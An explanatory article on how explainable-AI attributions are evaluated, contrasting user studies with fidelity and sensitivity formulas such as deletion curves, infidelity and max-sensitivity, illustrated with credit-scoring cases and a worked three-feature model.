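# Evaluating AI Explanations by Fidelity and Sensitivity Scores Instead of Human Tests

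## What is being evaluated, and the three ways to evaluate it

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops methods for showing people why an AI model produced a particular output. These people include loan applicants, doctors, fraud analysts and the engineers who build the models. Explanations can be wrong or useless, so researchers need to evaluate them, and in machine learning they mostly use formulas. A fidelity score measures how well an explanation matches what the model does. A sensitivity score measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Neither score requires human participants. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, analysed 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences and found that 56% claimed to test fidelity, while 11% included a user study.

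### One refused loan, explained several ways

Credit scoring is a convenient example because the same refusal can come with several kinds of explanation. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, trained a model on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applications from the 1970s, and treated any applicant with a predicted credit risk above 25% as refused. One applicant, with a predicted risk of 70%, had between 0 and 200 Deutschmarks in a checking account and wanted to repay over 48 months. The average among approved applicants was about 18 months.

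A feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its importance to one prediction. If the model turns a loan application with *d* entries into a risk score, the attribution is a list of *d* numbers, one for the loan's length, one for the checking account and so on. A positive number means the entry raised the score, and a negative number means it lowered the score. When the input is an image, the features are pixels, and researchers usually display the numbers as a heatmap over the image.

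Many methods produce such lists, and four of them recur throughout the literature:

- Gradient methods calculate how steeply the output rises or falls with a tiny change in each feature.
- LIME queries the model on invented inputs close to the real one, fits a simple linear formula to the answers, and reports the formula's weights.
- SHAP averages the contribution of a feature over all possible combinations of the other features.
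- Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline (a reference input that stands for absent features, such as all zeros) to the real input.

A counterfactual explanation instead describes a change to the application that would have reversed the decision, such as a shorter repayment period. The change may work only under certain conditions. In a loan example from *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), it works only as long as the applicant does not open a checking account and has savings above 100 Deutschmarks.

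Applicants are most likely to receive written reasons. US law requires a lender that refuses credit to state the "principal reasons". According to Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, the official interpretation of the rules requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, which makes fidelity a legal requirement. The consumer finance regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but lenders must still give accurate reasons. In the European Union, Article 86 of the AI Act provides a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions, including credit scoring.

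Written reasons often start as a feature attribution. Van den Bulck and colleagues gave a large language model the application and the applicant's three largest SHAP values, and it wrote a letter-like account that put the 48-month term first. Few applicants could make much use of a SHAP value of +0.135. A fluent paragraph is easier to read, but writing it adds another step at which the explanation can depart from the model being explained.

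### Why there is no answer key

Researchers grade a model's predictions by comparing them with the right answers, but they have no right answers for explanations of a real model. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, applied four attribution methods to a neural network's prediction that a patient had diabetes. SHAP counted the patient's body mass index as evidence against diabetes, while Integrated Gradients counted it as evidence for diabetes, and there is no way to tell from the data which is right.

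Asking experts does not help much here. A doctor can mark the part of a scan that ought to matter, but the model may have used something else, and a heatmap that matches the doctor's marking would then be plausible but wrong. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that when a heatmap highlights an odd region, an observer cannot tell whether the model or the explanation is flawed.

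"Importance" has no single definition, so full access to a model does not settle which features are important, even though it lets anyone compute the model's output for any input. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method depends on choices such as what counts as the absence of a feature and which reference the input is compared with. In their view, asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers.

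Shanklin and colleagues illustrate this with a credit example. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score (on the log-odds scale), but either one alone adds nothing. Past late payments add 3 points by themselves, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A SHAP-style method introduces the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each adds. Whichever of the first two factors comes second receives all 4 points, and each comes second in half of the orders, so each averages 2. A notice with room for two reasons would therefore list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the record of credit use contained an error, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant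 to check it.

Ranking factors by what happens when each one changes alone can also give the lender a poor answer. If a penalty applies whenever *either* of two factors is adverse, and both are, then changing only one does nothing, so neither is given any importance. Both procedures accurately describe the same fully specified model, but they disagree about the main reasons. The choice between them depends on whether the notice should divide up responsibility for the refusal or show the applicant something worth fixing.

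Researchers can get an answer key by building an artificial task around a rule they wrote. This is useful for experiments, but it is unclear how far the results apply to models whose rules nobody wrote. For real models, every evaluation method needs evaluating itself, a problem that *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) calls meta-evaluation.

### Three levels of evaluation

The standard classification of evaluation methods comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which sorts the methods by how much of the real situation each one keeps.

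**Application-grounded evaluation** tests explanations on the intended users doing the real task. If the explanations are meant to help doctors diagnose patients, researchers check whether doctors who use them make better diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim also wanted such experiments to compare the benefit with how much an explanation written by a person would have helped. A recent example is *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), which collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and, in most conditions, a chart of SHAP-type attributions. They decided whether the case was risky and rated their confidence, and the researchers recorded accuracy and time. Part of the study used public datasets on subjects such as maternal health, so only the professional analysts'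 reviews of real transactions fully meet the definition.

**Human-grounded evaluation** still tests explanations on people, but with a simplified task. Participants can be laypeople, so the experiments can be larger and cheaper. They might choose the better of two explanations, or say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. In the most common design, forward simulation, they predict the model's output from the input and the explanation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this design with 200 people. Each participant saw curves with a heatmap marking the stretch that supposedly decided the AI's classification, and predicted whether the AI would answer "A" or "B". The curves were artificial and the "AI" was a rule the researchers had fixed in advance, so they could control exactly how much of each heatmap was correct.

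**Functionally-grounded evaluation** replaces people with a proxy, a quantity that researchers measure instead of the one that matters, assuming the two are correlated. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues scored eight versions of SHAP this way before running their study with participants. In one test, they removed the supposedly most important features and recorded how quickly the model became uncertain. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduce or use such proxies and sorted the proxies into 41 groups.

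Later work often cites the classification but much less often mentions the condition that came with it. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered functionally-grounded evaluation most appropriate for a class of models, or a regularizer, that someone has already validated, for example in experiments with people. (A regularizer is a term in the training objective that favours some property, such as using few features.) If earlier experiments have shown that people can follow short decision trees, a researcher may reasonably rely on that evidence and work on making short decision trees more accurate without recruiting new participants.

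They allowed two exceptions, saying that a proxy may also be suitable when a method is not yet mature or when experiments on people would be unethical. Both are sensible, but "not yet mature" is vague, and a field that produces new methods every month can use it to justify proxies for a long time.

The condition does not literally cover fidelity scores for attributions, which are neither model classes nor regularizers, but its reasoning still applies. A higher score is evidence that an explanation helps people only if someone has shown that people do better with higher-scoring explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept evaluation by formula as long as it matches the claim. By that standard, the score is enough to support a claim to have improved a formal score, but a claim to help doctors requires tests with doctors, or at least with people doing a closely related task.

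They left open the question of which proxies suit which applications. To answer it, they proposed a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each explanation method. Each cell would record how well the method had worked on that task, such as how much a shallow decision tree helped doctors identify pneumonia in younger patients. Patterns in the table could then show which properties of an explanation matter for which tasks. They warned that the table would be expensive to build, since every cell requires an experiment in a real application.

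### Understanding, trust, reliance and team performance

Experiments with people measure several different things, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

*Understanding* means knowing how the model behaves, and researchers usually infer it from what a person can do. The usual test is forward simulation, in which a person predicts the model's output, but this measures only one of several abilities. Some participants in Baer and colleagues' study predicted the AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked which one it used.

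*Trust* is an attitude, which researchers measure with questionnaires. *Reliance* is a behaviour, measured by how often a person follows the AI's advice. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) takes this distinction from earlier work on automation by Lee and See. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) adds that reliance is appropriate only if the person can tell correct advice from incorrect and acts on the difference. Following incorrect advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance.

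*Team performance* is the accuracy of the person and the AI deciding together. It is complementary when it is higher than the accuracy of either one alone.

Reliance and team performance need separate measurement because two people can follow an AI equally often and get different results. Suppose the AI is right on seven of ten yes-or-no loan decisions, and two loan officers each follow it seven times. One follows the seven correct recommendations and rejects the three wrong ones, so all ten of her decisions are right. The other follows the three wrong recommendations and four of the correct ones, and gets four decisions right.

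*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which the four quantities did not all rise together. In it, 306 people judged ten loan applications each, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice. The other four could also explore SHAP values, counterfactuals and other explanations, through a dashboard or one of three chat interfaces. Explanations increased reliance, with final decisions agreeing with the AI 74% of the time without them and 85% to 89% of the time with them. Accuracy was 62% without explanations and between 63% and 67% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant, and every group was less accurate than the AI alone. In trust questionnaires, three of the four groups with explanations rated the system as more understandable and predictable than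 the group without them did, but explanations had no significant effect on general trust or perceived reliability.

Participants who used a chat interface run by a language model agreed with the AI as often as participants with the other interfaces, but scored significantly worse on the study's objective measure of understanding. That measure deserves some caution, because He and colleagues compared the features that participants named as most important to their own decisions with the SHAP ranking. This assumes that the SHAP ranking is correct and that a person who understands the model will decide as it does.

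Reliance can also exist without trust. Raees and Papangelis note that a person may have to rely on a system they do not highly trust, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research in which people accepted advice despite reservations about its source. Better understanding can also justifiably lower both trust and reliance. A loan officer who learns that a model ignores recent changes in income has good reason to follow it less often.

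### From score to benefit

A researcher who reports a better score and concludes that users will benefit is relying on a chain of three inferences.

1. **From score to true fidelity.** The explanation with the better score really does match the model's behaviour more closely. This can fail if the formula tests the model on inputs unlike anything in its training data, or if it builds in a definition of importance that does not suit the purpose. A sensitivity score needs an additional argument at this point, because an explanation can be perfectly steady and still be wrong.
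2. **From fidelity to understanding.** People who see the more accurate explanation learn more about the model. They may instead overlook the improvement, or find the explanation too complicated to use.
3. **From understanding to well-placed reliance and better decisions.** People who understand the model better follow it when it is right, overrule it when it is wrong, and so decide better. For a refused applicant, who has no AI advice to accept or reject, the equivalent benefit is spotting an error in the record or changing the thing that would get the next application approved.

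Evidence for one link does not establish the next. An engineer checking a model for faults may need only the first two links, while a bank buying an explanation tool for its loan officers needs all three. The last link also has the least support so far. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) cites a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found that adding an explanation did not significantly improve their quality.

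## How fidelity is scored

Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Researchers use fidelity scores to decide which explanation matches the model more closely.

Most of these scores come from the same kind of experiment. A researcher changes the input, runs the model again, and compares the change in output with the change the explanation implied. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published scores in a common form and found that they differ in which changed inputs to try, what counts as agreement, and how to combine the results into one number.

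In the formulas, f(x) is the model's output for the input x, and φᵢ is the importance an explanation gives to feature i. "Removing" a feature usually means replacing its value with a baseline value such as zero, since most models need a value for every feature.

### A model small enough to check by hand

Take a model with three features, *a*, *b* and *c*, and the output

f = 3a + 2bc

Suppose all three features equal 1 and the baseline is 0 for each, so the output is 5. Feature *a* adds 3 whatever the other two are. Features *b* and *c* together add 2 if both are present, and nothing if either is missing.

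Gradient × input, a simple attribution method, multiplies the slope of the output with respect to each feature by the feature's value. The slopes are 3, 2c and 2b, so the attribution is (3, 2, 2). Shapley values, which SHAP is designed to compute, split the joint effect of *b* and *c* equally, so the attribution is (3, 1, 1). Integrated Gradients also gives (3, 1, 1), because the slopes for *b* and *c* rise steadily from 0 to 2 between the baseline and the input.

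Multiplying a slope by its input shows how much that input contributed to the output, rather than how much the output would change if the input changed. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The slopes show that the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for only $10,000.

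Both attributions of the three-feature model are defensible. The numbers in (3, 2, 2) are exactly what the output loses when each feature is removed alone, but they add up to 7, more than the whole output. The numbers in (3, 1, 1) add up to 5, but they understate the loss from removing *b* or *c* alone.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes features in order of their claimed importance and tracks the output. If the explanation has found the features that matter, the output should fall quickly. In the early version, called pixel flipping, researchers switched the pixels of black-and-white images one at a time. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to colour photographs:

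1. Divide the image into small regions and rank them by the heatmap.
2. Replace the top-ranked region with random pixel values and record the model's score for the class it first predicted.
3. Replace the next region as well, and continue for L steps.
4. Average the drops in the score.

The result is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ (f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)), summed over k = 0, 1, …, L

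where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements. Researchers average this over many images, and a larger value is better.

Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images from each of three collections. They replaced the first 100 regions of 9 × 9 pixels, about 16% of each image, with random values, and repeated this ten times with new values. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score back through the network while preserving its total, had the largest AOPC on all three collections. As a check, they also ran the test with regions in random order. On one collection, heatmaps based on gradients did worse than the random order. They attributed this to the collection lying outside the network's training data.

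All five of these researchers had also helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation. They fairly point out that the test does not build in the principle behind their method, but other researchers in this literature have also scored their own methods on tests they designed. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced the best-known form of the deletion test together with a new attribution method, also called RISE, that did well on it. RISE hides random parts of an image and averages the model's responses, so the method and the test rely on similar operations.

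Their deletion score is the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability:

deletion score = ∫ p(t) dt, for t from 0 to 1

where p(t) is the probability after removing the top-ranked fraction t of the pixels. A lower score is better. The insertion score reverses the procedure. It starts from an image with the detail taken out, restores pixels in order of importance, and measures the area under the rising curve, so a higher score is better. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) discusses a photograph of an albatross with a deletion score of 0.27, and reads this as meaning that about 27% of the pixels must go before the model forgets the albatross. That reading is exact only if the probability stays at 1 and then drops straight to 0. A gradual decline can produce the same area.

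Petsiuk and colleagues used a different baseline for each test. For deletion, they replaced pixels with a constant grey, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion, they started from a blurred image, because restoring an oval patch to a blank canvas can make the classifier predict a balloon. Both choices are sensible ways to handle unnatural inputs, but they mean that the evaluation defines an "absent" pixel in two different ways.

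On the three-feature model, a deletion test cannot distinguish the two attributions. Both rank *a* first and leave *b* and *c* tied. If the researcher breaks the tie the same way for both, both produce the outputs 5, 2, 0, 0 and an AOPC of 3.25. An attribution of (100, 2, 1) would give the same results, because the curve depends only on the ranking of the features.

The number of removal steps can also change which method scores best, because two methods' curves can cross. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) ran pixel flipping on two image classifiers and found that the curve for Integrated Gradients fell by far the fastest at first, then stalled. It attributes this to the method finding the pixels to which the network is most sensitive but not the whole relevant pattern. Ancona and colleagues saw a different order on a handwritten digit. Occlusion, which measures the output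 drop from removing one feature at a time, had the larger effect over roughly the first 20 pixels, and Integrated Gradients had the larger effect after that. These results do not contradict each other, because the comparisons used different networks and different ways of removing pixels.

For data in columns, such as loan applications, some researchers add random noise to features instead of deleting them. The prediction gap on important features, one of Shanklin and colleagues' eight scores, is the average absolute change in the output when noise is added to the k highest-ranked features. A companion score measures the change when noise is added to all the other features, and a smaller change is better. Because these scores use absolute changes, rises and falls in the output count equally, whereas in AOPC they offset each other.

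### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness for text

For text, an explanation often takes the form of a rationale, a selection of words that supposedly account for the prediction. DeYoung and colleagues defined two scores for rationales in ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of language tasks. With p as the probability of the class that the model first predicted, they are

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the rationale)

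sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale alone)

A higher comprehensiveness score is better because deleting the important words should weaken the prediction. A lower sufficiency score is better, despite the name, because those words alone should support the prediction.

A rationale can score well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. Suppose that a film review contains the words "superb" and "moving", and that either word is enough to make a classifier confident that the review is positive. A rationale consisting of "superb" has a sufficiency near 0, which is ideal. Its comprehensiveness is also near 0, the worst result in this case, because "moving" keeps the classifier confident after "superb" is removed. The classifier uses both words, so whether the short rationale is faithful depends on whether it is meant to give an adequate reason or all the reasons.

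To apply the scores to a feature attribution, a researcher has to use its numbers to select a set of features. DeYoung and colleagues took the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and averaged the results. As with deletion curves, only the ranking affects the outcome.

### Correlation between attributions and output drops

Another family of scores uses the numbers as well as the ranking. Ancona and colleagues proposed a property called Sensitivity-n, which concerns fidelity despite its name. An attribution satisfies it if, for every set S of n features,

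Σ φᵢ over the features in S = f(x) − f(x without S)

In words, the attributions of the removed features should add up to the drop in output.

In the three-feature model, no attribution can meet this standard for every n, because one number per feature cannot describe how features interact. Removing features one at a time (n = 1) requires the attribution to be (3, 2, 2), which adds up to 7, but removing all three (n = 3) requires a total of 5. Ancona and colleagues proved that the five methods they studied, including Integrated Gradients and occlusion, satisfy the property for all n only when the model behaves linearly, meaning that each feature contributes independently of the others.

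They therefore measured how close each method came to satisfying it. For each input and set size, they drew 100 random sets of features and computed the correlation between the sum of each set's attributions and the drop in output when that set was removed. Set sizes ranged from one feature to about 80% of the features, and the results were averaged over a thousand inputs per dataset. Occlusion did best on very small sets, as its definition suggests, but its correlation fell as the sets grew. They recommended Integrated Gradients and similar methods for capturing the joint effects of many features. On a shallow network that classified film reviews, all methods gave the same, almost perfect result because the network was close to linear.

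Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, turned the idea into a single score. They fix the set size in advance, sample random sets S of that size, and compute

fidelity = corr (Σ φᵢ over S, f(x) − f(x with S at the baseline))

The best possible value is 1. Sampling only some of the sets can make the estimate inaccurate, since the number of possible sets is usually enormous.

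Another weakness of correlation is that it ignores scale, so multiplying every attribution by ten would not change the score. In the three-feature model, removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 3, 2 and 2. The Shapley attributions of 3, 1 and 1 correlate perfectly with these drops, even though the last two are half the size of the corresponding drops. Removing pairs of features lowers the output by 5, 5 and 2. The summed attributions for these pairs are 5, 5 and 4 for the gradient method and 4, 4 and 2 for Shapley, and both sets correlate perfectly with the drops.

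### Infidelity

Infidelity penalises errors of scale. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced the correlation with an average squared error and allowed any kind of perturbation:

infidelity = E (I·Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²

The perturbation I lists the amount to subtract from each feature, and the researcher chooses the probability distribution it is drawn from. Φ is the attribution. The product I·Φ multiplies each amount by the corresponding attribution and adds up the results, which gives the change in output that the explanation predicts. The term f(x) − f(x − I) is the change that actually occurs. E is the average over all perturbations. An infidelity of 0 means the explanation predicted every change correctly.

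In this formula, Φ gives an effect per unit of change, like a slope. For inputs of 1 and a baseline of 0, that is the same as the feature's contribution, so the two attributions of the three-feature model can go in as they stand. Removing *b* alone corresponds to I = (0, 1, 0). There are seven ways to remove at least one feature:

| Removed | Actual drop | Gradient × input predicts | Squared error | Shapley values predict | Squared error |
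|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| b | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a, b | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| a, c | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| b, c | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| a, b, c | 5 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

If all seven removals are equally likely, gradient × input has an infidelity of 8/7 and the Shapley values have 4/7, so the Shapley values do better. If the researcher removes only one feature at a time, gradient × input has an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values have 2/3, so gradient × input does better. The model, input, baseline and explanations are the same in both comparisons.

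Neither attribution has the lowest possible infidelity for the seven equally likely removals. The lowest is 5/14, for (3.25, 1.25, 1.25). Removing *a* always lowers the output by exactly 3, whichever other features are present, so its attribution should clearly be 3. The best-scoring explanation gives it 3.25 because overstating *a* slightly reduces the total error on the removals that also involve *b* or *c*.

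### How the perturbation determines the winner

Yeh and colleagues worked out in general which explanation minimises infidelity. Their solution is equivalent to fitting a linear regression with no constant term, in which the perturbations predict the output drops:

Φ* = (E(I Iᵀ))⁻¹ E(I (f(x) − f(x − I)))

This holds whenever the matrix E(I Iᵀ) has an inverse. The regression's coefficients are the explanation, and they naturally depend on which perturbations supply the data. Several well-known methods turn out to be the solution for a particular choice:

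- With a vanishingly small change to one feature at a time, the best explanation is the gradient.
- With one feature at a time set to zero, it is occlusion, after multiplying by the input.
- With random sets of features and a particular weighting of set sizes, it is the Shapley values, again after multiplying by the input.
- With every feature moved to the baseline at once, it is any explanation whose contributions add up to the total drop.

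Gradient × input had zero error on single removals in the table only because it gives the same scores as occlusion for that model. If the first term were 3a² instead of 3a, gradient × input would give *a* an importance of 6, although removing *a* would still lower the output by only 3.

The weighting that favours Shapley values is not the equal weighting in the table. For d features, it gives each set of size s a weight proportional to

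(d − 1) / (C(d, s) × s × (d − s))

where C(d, s) is the number of sets of that size. With three features, single removals and pairs have equal weight. For the removal of all three, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, which amounts to a strict rule that the attributions must add up to the total drop of 5. Gradient × input breaks that rule, and so does (3.25, 1.25, 1.25). Among the attributions that obey it, (3, 1, 1) has the smallest error.

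The last requirement in the list is the weakest. If the only perturbation were removing all the features of the three-feature model, the explanations (5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 5) would both have an infidelity of 0, although the second gives no credit to *a*.

Yeh and colleagues present their result as a way of designing explanations: a researcher decides which perturbations are meaningful, then derives the explanation that best predicts their effects. They argue that removing whole squares from a photograph is more sensible than removing scattered pixels, which takes away little information because the neighbouring pixels remain. On handwritten digits, the explanation they optimised for squares had an infidelity of 0.46, compared with 1.20 for SHAP, 1.88 for Integrated Gradients and 2.38 for the gradient method. They note that this was expected, because they computed these figures by removing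 squares. When they switched to the perturbations that match SHAP, SHAP had the lowest infidelity. They also tested 16 people, whose success at identifying what a model relied on broadly followed the infidelity scores.

A low infidelity score is hard to interpret unless the researcher states the perturbation and gives a reason for it. The reason could come from the explanation's purpose. Removing single entries makes sense if the explanation is for a refused loan applicant, who can correct one entry at a time. If a lender has to account for the whole refusal, it makes more sense to remove larger groups of entries.

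After choosing which features to remove, the researcher has to choose what to put in their place. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three common options: a fixed reference value, values from other records regardless of the remaining features, and values that typically occur alongside the remaining features. Suppose a researcher removes an applicant's income but leaves the occupation "surgeon". The second option could insert a student's income, while the third would insert the incomes of other surgeons. Sarpong and Commey note that these two options agree in general only if the features are statistically independent.

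The baseline can also change the Shapley values in the three-feature model. If the reference value for *c* were 1 instead of 0, replacing *c* would not change the output, and the values would be (3, 2, 0) instead of (3, 1, 1).

In *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data*, Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) report that fidelity results on tabular data often change when researchers adjust the evaluation settings. They conclude that a measured difference may come from the evaluation method rather than the quality of the explanations.

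### Agreement between a surrogate and the model nearby

The linear formula that LIME fits is a surrogate, a simple stand-in for the model around one input. If g is the surrogate, a natural fidelity score is the average squared gap between it and the model:

surrogate error = E (f(z) − g(z))², over inputs z near x

For a classifier, a researcher can instead count how often f and g choose the same class.

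Deciding what "near" means is difficult. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) points out that such methods sometimes leave the region unspecified, so it is unclear which other inputs the surrogate applies to.

For the three-feature model, which of the same two attributions as before has higher fidelity depends on the size of the region. A linear surrogate fitted very close to the input has the weights 3, 2 and 2. Its error is only 0.02 when *b* and *c* are both 0.9, but 2 when they are both 0. A linear surrogate fitted to all eight combinations of present and absent features has the weights 3, 1 and 1. Its error is never more than 0.5 on those combinations, and its average squared error over them is 0.25, compared with 1 for the first surrogate. Close to the input it is less accurate than the first, with an error of 0.32 when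 *a* is 1 and *b* and *c* are 0.9.

Dasgupta and colleagues propose a score that avoids drawing a region around the input. Their measure of consistency is the probability that another input with the same explanation also has the same prediction:

consistency = Pr (f(x′) = f(x), given that x and x′ have the same explanation)

LIME's explanations can lack fidelity when LIME describes a document only by which words are present. Two documents with the same words in a different order would then get the same surrogate, even if the model classifies them differently.

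A second measure, called sufficiency, applies to explanations that state a rule. It differs from the ERASER score of the same name. If a model labels one photograph "savannah" because it contains a zebra, then other photographs containing a zebra should get the same label, even if the system explains them in another way. Sufficiency is the proportion of those other photographs that get the same label. Both measures depend on which inputs occur in practice. For example, if an explanation of an animal classifier ignores marsupials, it could score well in North America and badly in Australia.

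### When the formulas disagree

The choice of formula can reverse a ranking even when the researcher fixes the baseline and the method of removal. Shanklin and colleagues proved this with a model that has four on-or-off features, all of them on, and an output of 20. Switching off each feature alone lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compared three attributions and took the top two features of each as its rationale:

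| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different attribution does best on each score. The attribution (12, 3, 2, 1) exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, so its infidelity is 0. But its top two features alone produce an output of only 1 out of 20, so it scores worst of the three on sufficiency, and it also scores worst on comprehensiveness. The model is fairly ordinary, in that switching a feature on never lowers its output.

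Shanklin and colleagues argue that fidelity means the accuracy of a claim about the model, and that a list of numbers alone does not determine what that claim is. The list could be read as a prediction of the effect of each change, a ranking of the features, or a selection of a group that matters. They therefore do not regard two of these scores as failed attempts to measure what the third measures correctly. In their view, the evaluator has to decide which claim to test before choosing a formula. That seems right for the cases in the table, because all the calculations are correct. It does put a burden on anyone who reports a single fidelity score, since the score could be high for a claim that the user of the explanation would never think of making.

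### Overlap with a planted ground truth

Artificial tasks with a known answer avoid some of these choices. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, maintains an online catalogue of evaluation measures that describes several ways to build such tasks. One is to create images from simple shapes and label them by a fixed rule about the shapes. Another is to insert a trigger, such as a small patch, that changes the model's prediction and is therefore the known cause. Researchers also generate columns of random numbers and compute the labels from only some of them, or combine several images into a mosaic in which only one tile is relevant to the predicted class.

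The score then measures overlap between the features that the explanation highlights and the features in the planted answer:

- Precision is the share of the highlighted features that are in the planted answer.
- Recall is the share of the planted answer that the explanation highlights.
- Intersection over union is the number of features in both, divided by the number in either.

If the planted patch has 10 pixels and the heatmap highlights 20, of which 8 are in the patch, precision is 0.4, recall is 0.8 and intersection over union is 8/22, or about 0.36. Another common score is the total attribution inside the planted region, often given as a share of the attribution across the whole image.

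Overlap usually measures only whether an explanation identifies the features that matter, not how much each one matters. If the three-feature model had a fourth input that it didn't use, the explanations (3, 2, 2, 0) and (3, 1, 1, 0) would both match the planted answer perfectly.

The approach also assumes that a model which predicts accurately has learned the planted rule. A trained network might have found another cue that works equally well, and according to the catalogue, artificial datasets can have more than one valid rationale. The catalogue cites a recommendation to score explanations only where the model's prediction is correct and sufficiently confident. Baer and colleagues avoided the problem by using the rule itself as the "AI", but this meant they did not test a trained model.

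Researchers often apply the same overlap formulas to regions that people have drawn. In the pointing game, a heatmap scores a hit if its highest point lies inside a box that someone drew around the object, and the final score is the proportion of hits. This measures plausibility instead of fidelity, because the box marks where a person would look. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that if a classifier recognises a car partly from the road it is on, a heatmap that correctly highlights the road scores lower. Samek and colleagues describe a classifier that distinguishes a handwritten 3 from an 8 partly by the blank space on the left, where an 8 would have strokes. A person outlining the digit would leave that space out.

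## How sensitivity is scored, and how it relates to fidelity

To score sensitivity, a researcher changes the input slightly, runs the explanation method again and measures how far the new attribution is from the old one. A lower score is better.

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives a practical reason for wanting stability. Users often assume that an explanation of one input also holds for inputs that look the same to them, and they may make a bad decision if it does not. An attacker could also exploit instability by making invisible changes to a medical scan that move the heatmap away from a tumour without changing the model's prediction.

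In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) found two versions of a dog photograph that a person could hardly tell apart. The classifier gave the same breed a probability of 0.7308 for one and 0.7307 for the other, but their gradient heatmaps were very different.

### Max-sensitivity and the local Lipschitz ratio

The most common score, max-sensitivity, comes from the same paper as infidelity. Yeh and colleagues define it as the largest change in the explanation within a radius r of the input:

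max-sensitivity = max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Φ(x) is the attribution for the input x. The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, usually the square root of the sum of their squares.

For the model f = 3a + 2bc with a baseline of 0, gradient × input gives (3a, 2bc, 2bc) and the Shapley values are (3a, bc, bc). At the input (1, 1, 1) with r = 0.1, gradient × input changes most when *b* and *c* both rise by about 0.07, moving the attribution from (3, 2, 2) to (3, 2.29, 2.29), a distance of 0.41. The Shapley values change most when *a* alone rises by 0.1, moving them from (3, 1, 1) to (3.3, 1, 1), a distance of 0.30.

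The Shapley values are therefore more stable here, but the margin depends on how sensitivity is measured. If each feature can move by up to 0.1 independently of the others, the scores are 0.67 and 0.42. With the original radius, dividing each score by the length of the original attribution gives 0.10 and 0.09. A fair comparison needs some adjustment of this kind, because otherwise halving all of a method's attributions would halve its sensitivity.

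Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola instead divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input:

local Lipschitz ratio = max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ / ‖y − x‖, over all y ≠ x within r of x

In the example, the ratio is 4.14 for gradient × input and 3 for the Shapley values. Max-sensitivity cannot exceed this ratio times r.

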